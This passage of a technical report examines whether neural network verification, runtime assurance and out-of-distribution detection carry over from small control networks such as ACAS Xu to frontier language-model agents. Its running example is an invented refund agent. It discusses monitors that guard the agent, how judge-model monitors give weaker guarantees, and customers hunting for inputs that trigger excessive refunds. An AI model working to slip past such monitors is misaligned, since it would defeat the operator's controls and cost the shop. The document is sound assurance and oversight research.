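# Applying neural network verification, runtime assurance and out-of-distribution detection to frontier AI models

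## Three assurance techniques and the systems they were built for

Neural network assurance means gathering evidence that a system containing a neural network is safe enough for its intended use. A neural network computes its output using numerical parameters learned from examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Cars, aircraft and robots mostly use neural networks in two roles. A perception network turns sensor data, such as camera images, into labels or measurements. A control network computes commands for a physical system, such as steering or thrust. Engineers have developed three assurance techniques for both roles: proving properties of the network, pairing it with a monitor that can switch to a safe fallback, and detecting inputs unlike its training data.

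Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present, they are large language models and the agents that companies build on them. Their developers face the same problem with far larger networks and far less precisely defined tasks, and the older techniques are an obvious place to look for help. However, the terms are easier to borrow than the methods. A vendor can call a chatbot "verified" after applying little of the original method, so it helps to know what an aircraft engineer commits to by using that word.

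### Why safety engineers want more than tests

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly or failing harmlessly. The standards differ by industry (ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for airborne software, IEC 62304 for medical device software), but all of them require more evidence from the developer as the possible harm grows. According to the trade publication The Air Current, aviation's five levels of rigour run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. IEC 62304 has three classes, and its strictest requirements apply to software that could contribute to death or serious injury.

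Testing alone cannot supply this evidence for the most serious failures, because showing that a failure is rare enough takes too many trials. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no worse than p, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5 percent, which takes about 3/p failure-free miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a figure of 275 million miles without a death for a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A large commercial fleet can cover that distance, but only after release, and strictly speaking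 the count restarts whenever the network is retrained.

Testing alone cannot feasibly show that an aircraft system is reliable enough. Random testing can measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for life-critical software in general.

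Makers of conventional software get around this with evidence about how they built it. They trace code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither practice works for neural networks. No one can trace an individual parameter to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage.

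Regulators have responded by starting with less critical functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed a route to approval with Collins Aerospace for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B. The first release of ED-324, a joint European and American standard, will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, the European body helping to draft the standard, still listed it as under development in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) insisted that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and listed large language models among the emerging technologies it still wanted to discuss.

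Other industries are no further along. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) notes that carmakers have a new document on machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, while the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks in safety systems.

### What each technique promises

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, which states precisely which inputs are covered and what the output must satisfy for each of them. Fink and colleagues write this as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the network, X the set of covered inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. X may contain infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Most tools restrict X to a small neighbourhood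 around one known input, and the best have handled networks with tens of thousands of neurons. The proof applies only to the specified f, X and Y, so verifying a collision-avoidance network does not protect against a faulty radar.

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe during operation by checking an untrusted component and overriding it when needed. Its best-known form is the simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control from an untrusted controller to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires full assurance of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not of the component they guard. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues state that this approach depends on the monitor detecting trouble early enough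 for the fallback to correct it, and on the fallback being trustworthy. They applied this to one drone following another, with braking as the fallback. Their proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box. It also showed that the time between the monitor's checks must not exceed the time the drone takes to brake from its top speed to its minimum speed.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike those in a stated reference set, usually the training data. A perception network trained on daytime roads will still label images taken at night, perhaps with high confidence. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers evaluate the detector by its recall, the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. OOD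 detection gives the weakest assurance of the three techniques, because a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. An alarm is therefore a reason for caution, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the network's output is correct.

The techniques can be combined. An OOD detector can serve as the monitor in a simplex architecture, and engineers can formally verify the monitor and the fallback even when they cannot verify the network. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction between AI used inside a safety function and a non-AI safety function that protects AI-controlled equipment. The network needs assurance in the first case, and the non-AI safety function needs it in the second.

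### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype neural networks have become a standard test case for verification. The system describes an encounter with another aircraft by seven quantities: the distance and angle to that aircraft, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is necessary. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

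The collision avoidance system's designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table held scores for 120 million situations and took over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. They trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. In simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most safety and operational measures and slightly worse on one.

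The version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used for their proofs in *Reluplex* has 45 separate networks, one for each combination of previous advice and a range of times to loss of vertical separation, leaving each with five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 300 in all, and five outputs that score the advisories. Counting the connections gives about 13,000 parameters per network. An earlier certification effort had simulated 1.5 million encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged was not enough to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

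These networks are a research prototype. The operational system relies on certified lookup tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), which compares five of the networks with those tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables advise no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where they call for a turn. Some of that gap may arise because the tables in this comparison cover roughly 450 million states, while the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million. Even so, high average agreement can hide poor agreement in the states where a collision threatens.

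### An agent that answers email and issues refunds

The second running example is an invented online shop that lets an agent built on a frontier model answer customers' emails and pay refunds.

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs an estimated probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. After "Your refund has been", the token "issued" might get 60 percent and "declined" 10 percent. A surrounding program picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs, and the input to each run includes all the tokens picked so far.

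An agent can also call tools. The shop's developers describe tools in the model's input for looking up an order, sending a reply and issuing a refund. The model itself still only produces text. When it writes a command in an agreed format, such as a refund with an order number and an amount of 30 euros, ordinary software reads the command, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

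The two examples differ greatly in size. Frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, but the largest version of Llama 3.1, an older model whose weights Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 30 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

The inputs also differ. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers with known limits, so its possible inputs form a box, and a small change in distance changes the encounter only slightly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token emails, and adding the word "not" can reverse what a customer wants. There is also a table of right answers for the ACAS Xu networks, but none for customer emails.

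In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see "severe scalability and specification challenges" in verifying large models directly. They prefer to prove properties of the components and interfaces around the model and put a simplex layer underneath. Their paper is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots. It is evidence of where fourteen specialists expect progress, but it doesn't show how well the plan would work on an agent that handles money.

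### Grading a claim of transfer

When someone applies one of these techniques to a frontier model, the result falls into one of four degrees.

1. Guarantee intact: the method works on the frontier model and establishes as much as it did on the small network. For the refund agent this could be a proof that no email whatsoever leads the model to request a refund above the price paid.
2. Weaker guarantee: the method still works, but it establishes less, such as an upper limit on how often excessive requests occur among emails like last month's.
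3. Arrangement only: developers copy the layout of the parts, for example a monitor in front of the refund tool, without the evidence that made the original parts trustworthy.
4. Vocabulary only: developers borrow the question or the term. They may ask whether an email is "out of distribution" with no reference set to compare it against.

A degree applies to a technique paired with a particular property. Suppose a short program reads the price from the shop's own database and blocks any refund above it. If engineers have verified the program and the agent has no other way to pay, this is runtime assurance with its full guarantee for that one limit. If the program is replaced with a second language model that rates whether a refund seems fair, the system keeps the arrangement of runtime assurance but loses the guarantee.

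A reader can find the degree by asking five questions about the claim. For example, the shop might announce that "formal verification" prevents its agent from issuing improper refunds.

- What is the property? "Improper" has no mathematical meaning until someone supplies one. "Above the price paid" has.
- Which inputs does the result cover? It could be every possible email, or rewordings of fifty test messages.
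- At what scale did it work? A proof about a model with a few million parameters does not carry over to the one that the shop runs.
- Does it assume an adversary? A proof for every input in X holds no matter who picks the input. A measured failure rate holds only while emails keep arriving as they did during the measurement, and a customer who stands to gain 900 euros has a reason to go looking for the rare message that works.
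- What happens after an alarm? The following drone brakes. The shop can hold a refund for a clerk at little cost, but it cannot recall an email it has already sent. EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and a clerk with 500 alarms a day, nearly all of them false, may soon be approving refunds unread.

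## Stating the property to be assured

Engineers have to specify a property before they can prove, enforce or measure it. For a perception or control network, the specification can be a few lines of arithmetic, but some of the shop's most important requirements for the refund agent have no formula.

### Specifications for perception and control networks

The most common specification for a perception network is local robustness. It starts from one known input x, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and requires the same label for every input x′ within a distance ε of x:

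‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single number. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.01, so the covered inputs form a box around x. The network gives each label a score, and the condition holds if "stop sign" has the highest score for every input in the box.

The specification can be written without defining what a stop sign looks like, because it relies only on the plainly true assumption that tiny changes in brightness never turn a stop sign into something else. But its coverage is narrow, since a photograph of the same sign from another angle falls outside the box.

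For a control network, engineers can often state the rule they care about directly. One ACAS Xu rule covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching head-on:

- The distance to the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the two aircraft almost face each other.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

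These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. All of these are linear constraints, which compare weighted sums of the variables with fixed numbers. To check the rule, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input within the limits for which the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to those of all four other advisories. If none exists, the rule holds. The annual competition for verification tools uses the same convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For local robustness, a counterexample is an input in the box for which the network chooses another label.

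A precisely stated rule can still be wrong. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. A verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.

Verification tools read these conditions in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network, a limit that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists among the format's weaknesses as a specification language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that can also describe several networks, several copies of one network, multiple inputs and outputs, and values inside the network. Copies are useful because some properties compare two runs. For example, to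 state that a braking network never brakes less hard when the obstacle is closer, an engineer needs two copies of the network, a distance for each, and an inequality between their outputs. The new version also requires engineers to declare number types, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds them. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format.

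The format allows only arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or" over the numbers that enter, pass through or leave a network. For a language model, it could express that the token "issued" must score below the token "declined" after a certain email. To express that the customer must not be misled, someone would first have to turn that requirement into numbers.

### Why distance is a poor guide to meaning

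Local robustness is harder to apply to text than to images, because nearby images show the same thing, while text with opposite meanings can have nearby embeddings. An embedding is the set of numbers a language model uses to represent a token or a whole sentence. If an engineer drew a box around the embedding of "I want a refund" and required the same response throughout, the box could also include sentences that mean the opposite.

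A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" in three embedding models. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding, identical except for the words "very well", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

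This happens because embedding models infer a word's meaning from the words around it, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, and "approved" and "refused" appear in much the same contexts. Language models do still encode the difference. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) finds that probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, can separate synonyms from antonyms, though cosine similarity does not do so reliably. A better measure of meaning may therefore be possible, but it would also be a trained model that makes errors.

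Boxes around embeddings also miss most of the sentences they should contain. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, trained small networks to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and requests for medical advice. A chatbot required to disclose that it is not human has to recognise the first kind however the user phrases it. They drew a box around each of 3,400 identity questions and 989 medical ones, and used a verifier to try to prove that every point in the box got the right label. They also generated rewordings of the questions and counted how many fell inside any box.

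| Box around each question | Identity: boxes proved | Identity: rewordings inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box fitted to sample rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have the highest share proved, but they contain almost nothing except the original questions. Fitting the box to sample rewordings helps, especially for medical questions, where a stronger verifier raised the proved share from 50 to 62 percent. But most of the rewordings were typos and small edits to single words, which makes this an easy test. Rewordings can also change a question's meaning. A language model reworded a question about whether the user was chatting to a human as one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If a box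 includes this sentence, the network has to give it the wrong label for the box to be proved.

### Covering a set of strings

A specification can define the covered sentences directly instead of using a distance. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) and *SAFER* (2020) do this with a list of permitted replacements for each word. The classifier must give the correct label whichever replacements an attacker chooses. If 20 words in an email have five options each, counting the original word, the set contains 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, emails. The replacements must be chosen carefully, because taking the nearest words in embedding space as synonyms, as *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) does, can again allow opposites.

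Even 95 trillion emails cover few of the ways to make the same request, because they all keep the original word order. *VeriLadder* (2026) shows how far real paraphrases of written computer chip specifications can differ from the originals. Of 33,317 paraphrases that stated all the critical facts, 32,393 determined the same circuit. Those paraphrases changed a median of 81 percent of the tokens and shared only 7 percent of their four-word sequences with the original. Customers who write "the parcel never came, I want my money back" and "still waiting for my order, please reverse the charge" want the same thing, but swapping synonyms cannot turn one message into the other.

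*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is infeasible to avoid choosing a set of inputs by testing every possible string. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are roughly Vⁿ strings of up to n tokens. For V = 100,000 and n = 20, that is (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings, even though 20 tokens is only a sentence or two. A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need 10⁸² seconds to check them all, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

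If a verifier can only run the model and look at its answers, then in the worst case it needs about as many queries as there are strings to be sound, however cleverly it chooses them. Agarwal and colleagues write this bound as Ω(|D|). Suppose the verifier certifies a model after trying every string but one. Another model could give the same answers on all of those strings and fail on the last. The verifier would certify that model too, so it is not sound.

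This lower bound does not rule out every proof about a language model. A verifier that reads the network's parameters can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the ACAS Xu proofs do, and a tester who accepts a small chance of error needs far fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that D needs a structure that the verifier can exploit, such as that of a regular language (a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise). They also propose approximating the model by a weighted automaton (a finite-state machine with numbers on its transitions), but have not yet tried this on a real-world transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

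The shop could create a structured set by replacing emails with a web form that takes an eight-digit order number and one of twelve reasons. A short pattern would then describe every valid submission. But the shop wanted a language model because customers write in their own words.

Another approach is to limit how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A network is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K × d. Suppose K is 10 and the highest score leads the next by 2. A change smaller than 0.1 moves each score by less than 1, so the same score stays highest. A single K would provide a guarantee of this kind around every input.

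Agarwal and colleagues reject such global bounds for three reasons. First, K refers to distances between embeddings, while the requirement is about strings. Second, the bounds multiply from layer to layer, so a limit of 2 per layer over 100 layers allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Third, a small K makes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step, less selective, but a model must react strongly to the "not" in "do not refund me". Agarwal and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but cite earlier ones in which global limits reduced accuracy and gave guarantees only over tiny distances. Better estimates of K could weaken the point about multiplying layers, but even a perfect estimate would leave the mismatch between distance and meaning.

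### Which requirements have a formula

The output side of the specification is no easier, because whether a reply is deceptive depends on facts outside the text. "Your refund will arrive within five days" is honest if the shop has approved the refund and deceptive if the shop has refused it. "Refunds usually arrive within five days" may be true either way, but it still misleads a customer whose refund the shop has refused.

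Harm similarly depends on what the reader does next. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) note that some laboratory protocols serve both benign and harmful experiments, and that people can split some harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps. They call human disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures can balance different views. Developers instead publish "model specifications" or "constitutions" in ordinary language. These can guide training and human judgement, but a verifier cannot check a network against them until someone translates them into mathematics.

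The refund agent's requirements fall into three groups:

1. Exactly checkable: a short program can decide from the agent's command and the shop's records whether the agent has complied. Examples are "no refund above the limit" and "refund only the card that paid".
2. Checkable only by another model: "no misleading reply" belongs here. People agree on most clear cases, so the shop can collect labelled examples and have a model judge new replies.
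3. Not yet definable: "treat customers fairly" has no settled meaning. People who disagree about fairness will label the same reply differently, so the shop has no agreed answers against which to test a judge.

Rules that can be checked exactly still need careful wording. If the shop only requires each refund to be no more than the price, the agent can refund the same order in full twice. The rule should limit the total: r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ p, where the r's are all refunds on an order and p is the price paid. Ordinary software around the agent can then enforce this rule.

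To rule out misleading replies, the shop could require that the judge model give every reply a score below 0.5. This condition is precise, but it only excludes replies that the judge scores as misleading. If the judge gives half-truths low scores, an agent proven to satisfy the condition could still tell them. The shop could instead require every amount and date in a reply to match the order record. A program can check this, at least when the agent writes amounts and dates in a fixed format, but a reply can still mislead when all its numbers are correct.

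### How far logic can extend the exact group

Some researchers try to make more requirements exactly checkable by treating rule-following as logic. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses propositional Horn logic, in which every statement is either true or false and every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". The shop's policy might contain two such rules:

- If the parcel is late and unopened, the order is refundable.
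- If the order is refundable and the customer paid by card, refund the card.

Suppose the parcel is late and unopened, and the customer paid by card. The first step adds "refundable" to the known facts, the second adds "refund the card", and after that no rule adds anything new. Xue defines correct rule-following by three properties. Monotonicity means the agent keeps every known fact, such as the fact that the customer paid by card. Maximality means the agent applies every rule whose conditions hold. Soundness means it adds nothing else, such as a voucher that no rule mentions. If the agent records its facts at each step, a program can check all three properties exactly, and so check whether the agent followed the refund policy. Xue proves that small transformers can follow such rules faithfully.

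However, the framework covers less than a real policy does. Because it is monotonic, a conclusion can't be withdrawn when an exception is found, so "unless the item was on sale" has to become a separate fact, "not on sale", that someone establishes beforehand. Amounts also have to become yes-or-no statements such as "below the limit".

A larger gap lies between the customer's email and the facts. Someone or something must decide whether "I only looked inside the box" means that the parcel is unopened. Language models can translate sentences into logic, but *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) finds that rewording a mathematical statement can change the translation or make it invalid. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) studies this problem by applying 60 rewriting rules to 185 undergraduate theorems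 and 244 olympiad problems. It counts two translations as equivalent only when a proof search can derive each from the other.

Newer models may translate more consistently, and the chip paraphrases in *VeriLadder* show that very different wordings can preserve an exact meaning. But chip designers can compare a wording with a circuit, and mathematicians can at least test whether two formulas are equivalent, while the shop has no such reference for what a customer meant. It can measure how often the translation agrees with its clerks, which again makes this step one of the requirements that need another model. It could also ask customers to tick a box marked "unopened". The tick would record exactly what the customer claimed, but not whether the claim was true.

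## Proving a property of a small network

Once engineers have written a property as linear constraints, a verifier must show that no covered input breaks it. Standard algorithms could do this quickly if the whole network were linear, but the activation functions between the layers are nonlinear. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and it is linear within each state. A verifier could try every combination of states and solve a linear problem for each, but the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

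### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu proofs

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier built by Katz and colleagues, puts off choosing states for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that has nothing to do with the simplex architecture. It works as follows:

1. Describe a counterexample with linear equations and limits, using the network's weights. Give each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and ignore the link between them for now.
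2. Start with values that may break some of the limits, and repair them one at a time.
3. Once all the limits hold, find a ReLU whose output does not equal max(0, input), and change one of the two values. This may break a limit elsewhere, so return to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into two branches, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
5. Stop with a counterexample if all the limits and all the ReLUs hold at once. Stop with a proof if every branch ends in a contradiction.

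Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, the ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the tightened limits determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

Reluplex proved the head-on rule from the previous section for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours total. Another rule caps the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. For one network, it found an input where the advice disagreed with the original lookup table. The researchers had already seen signs of this fault in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining.

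Reluplex did much better than general-purpose solvers. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. But its running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Around one test point, it proved local robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in 6 seconds and needed four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

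Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since anyone can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether that clause holds:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

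This gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. For "not A", the network uses 1 − a. The results for n clauses add up to n only when all the clauses hold, and a few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. All known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, although many practical problems are far easier.

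### Interval bound propagation

Newer tools begin with a fast approximation called bound propagation. It works through the network layer by layer to compute limits that the outputs cannot exceed for any input in a given set. If every output within these limits satisfies the specification, the property holds.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b:

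l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b

u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Where a weight is negative, a larger input gives a smaller output, so the lower limit of y uses the upper limit of x. At a ReLU, the tool applies max(0, ·) to both limits. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

The interval method can give ranges that are too wide because it does not track how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ then lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, the interval method gives [−4, 4] for the sum. But y₁ can be 2 only if both inputs are 1, and then y₂ is 0. Writing the sum in terms of the inputs gives (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2].

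The error compounds with depth. Applying the same layer twice turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂). After ten applications, each output is 32 times the corresponding input and lies in [−32, 32]. The intervals double at every layer and reach [−1,024, 1,024], which is 32 times too wide. In general, the interval width over k layers grows like ρᵏ, where ρ is the growth rate the weights would produce if they were all positive, without the cancellation that keeps the real outputs small.

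Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this in networks from an earlier verification competition when they replaced more precise bounds with intervals in parts of each network. The final limits moved by up to 5.6 in a network labelled as having four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one labelled as having six such layers. The limits were still sound, but limits that loose rarely prove anything useful.

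### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

CROWN, a more precise form of bound propagation, keeps track of the dependence on the inputs. It bounds each output from below and above by linear functions of the network's inputs, working backwards from the output as in the calculation that gave 2x₁. A ReLU whose input range is entirely positive or entirely negative is already linear. If its input x can have either sign, with l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

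λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

A small example shows what the choice of slope does. Let z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 2, and suppose the property is that z never falls below −0.25. In fact z is never negative. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, the upper line for the second ReLU is (x + 2)/4. Using λx for the first gives:

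z ≥ λx − (x + 2)/4 = (λ − 1/4)x − 1/2

With λ = 0, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −1, which is no better than the interval bound. With λ = 1, it is −2. The best choice is λ = 1/4, which gives −0.5. Alpha-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting each neuron's slope to tighten the final bound. Every slope it tries is valid, so the bound still holds if the search goes poorly, though it may be loose.

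Here even the best slope gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. A tool using only CROWN or alpha-CROWN, which are sound but incomplete methods, has to return "unknown".

Branch-and-bound makes them complete. The tool splits the problem at the first ReLU and bounds each half separately:

- If x is negative, both ReLUs output zero, so z = 0.
- If x is zero or positive, the first ReLU outputs x. The second now has an input between −1 and 1, so its upper line is x/2, and z ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0.

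Both halves satisfy the property, so one split is enough to prove it. If a half had remained undecided, the tool would have split it again. Once the tool has fixed every ReLU in a branch, the remaining problem is linear and a linear solver can solve it exactly. The number of branches can double with each split, but good bounds limit this growth by letting the tool discard branches early.

Beta-CROWN makes this step fast on graphics processors (GPUs). It adds adjustable variables that represent the splits and optimises them together with the slopes, so it does not need to solve a linear program for each branch. A GPU can then process thousands of branches at once.

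### What the best tools can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the broadest comparison of these tools. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues presented results for 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Teams chose between cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran on a machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU, and three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Each benchmark's proposers chose its time limits, such as 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu.

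Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. They lost no points for running out of time. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each of the 24 benchmarks so that the best tool received 100 points.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines alpha-CROWN's slopes with beta-CROWN's branching. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 and solved 3,164 instances (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It also won in 2025, in a smaller field of seven ranked tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 instances. Two researchers created it in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code.

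The benchmarks vary greatly in size and difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
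| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, including those that Reluplex had failed to settle. The original problem is therefore essentially solved for that kind of network.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the table, which has 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel. It solved far fewer instances for the transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters but contain attention layers, an obstacle discussed in the next section. The percentages also depend on how the instances were chosen. For the transformers, the proposers discarded images that a basic method could already verify, so the remaining ones are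 harder than average.

An instance also counts as solved when the verifier shows that the property is false. The sentence classifiers in the benchmark come from Casadio and colleagues' work on boxes around embeddings. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. These counterexamples need not correspond to any real sentence.

### Verifying a controller in its surroundings

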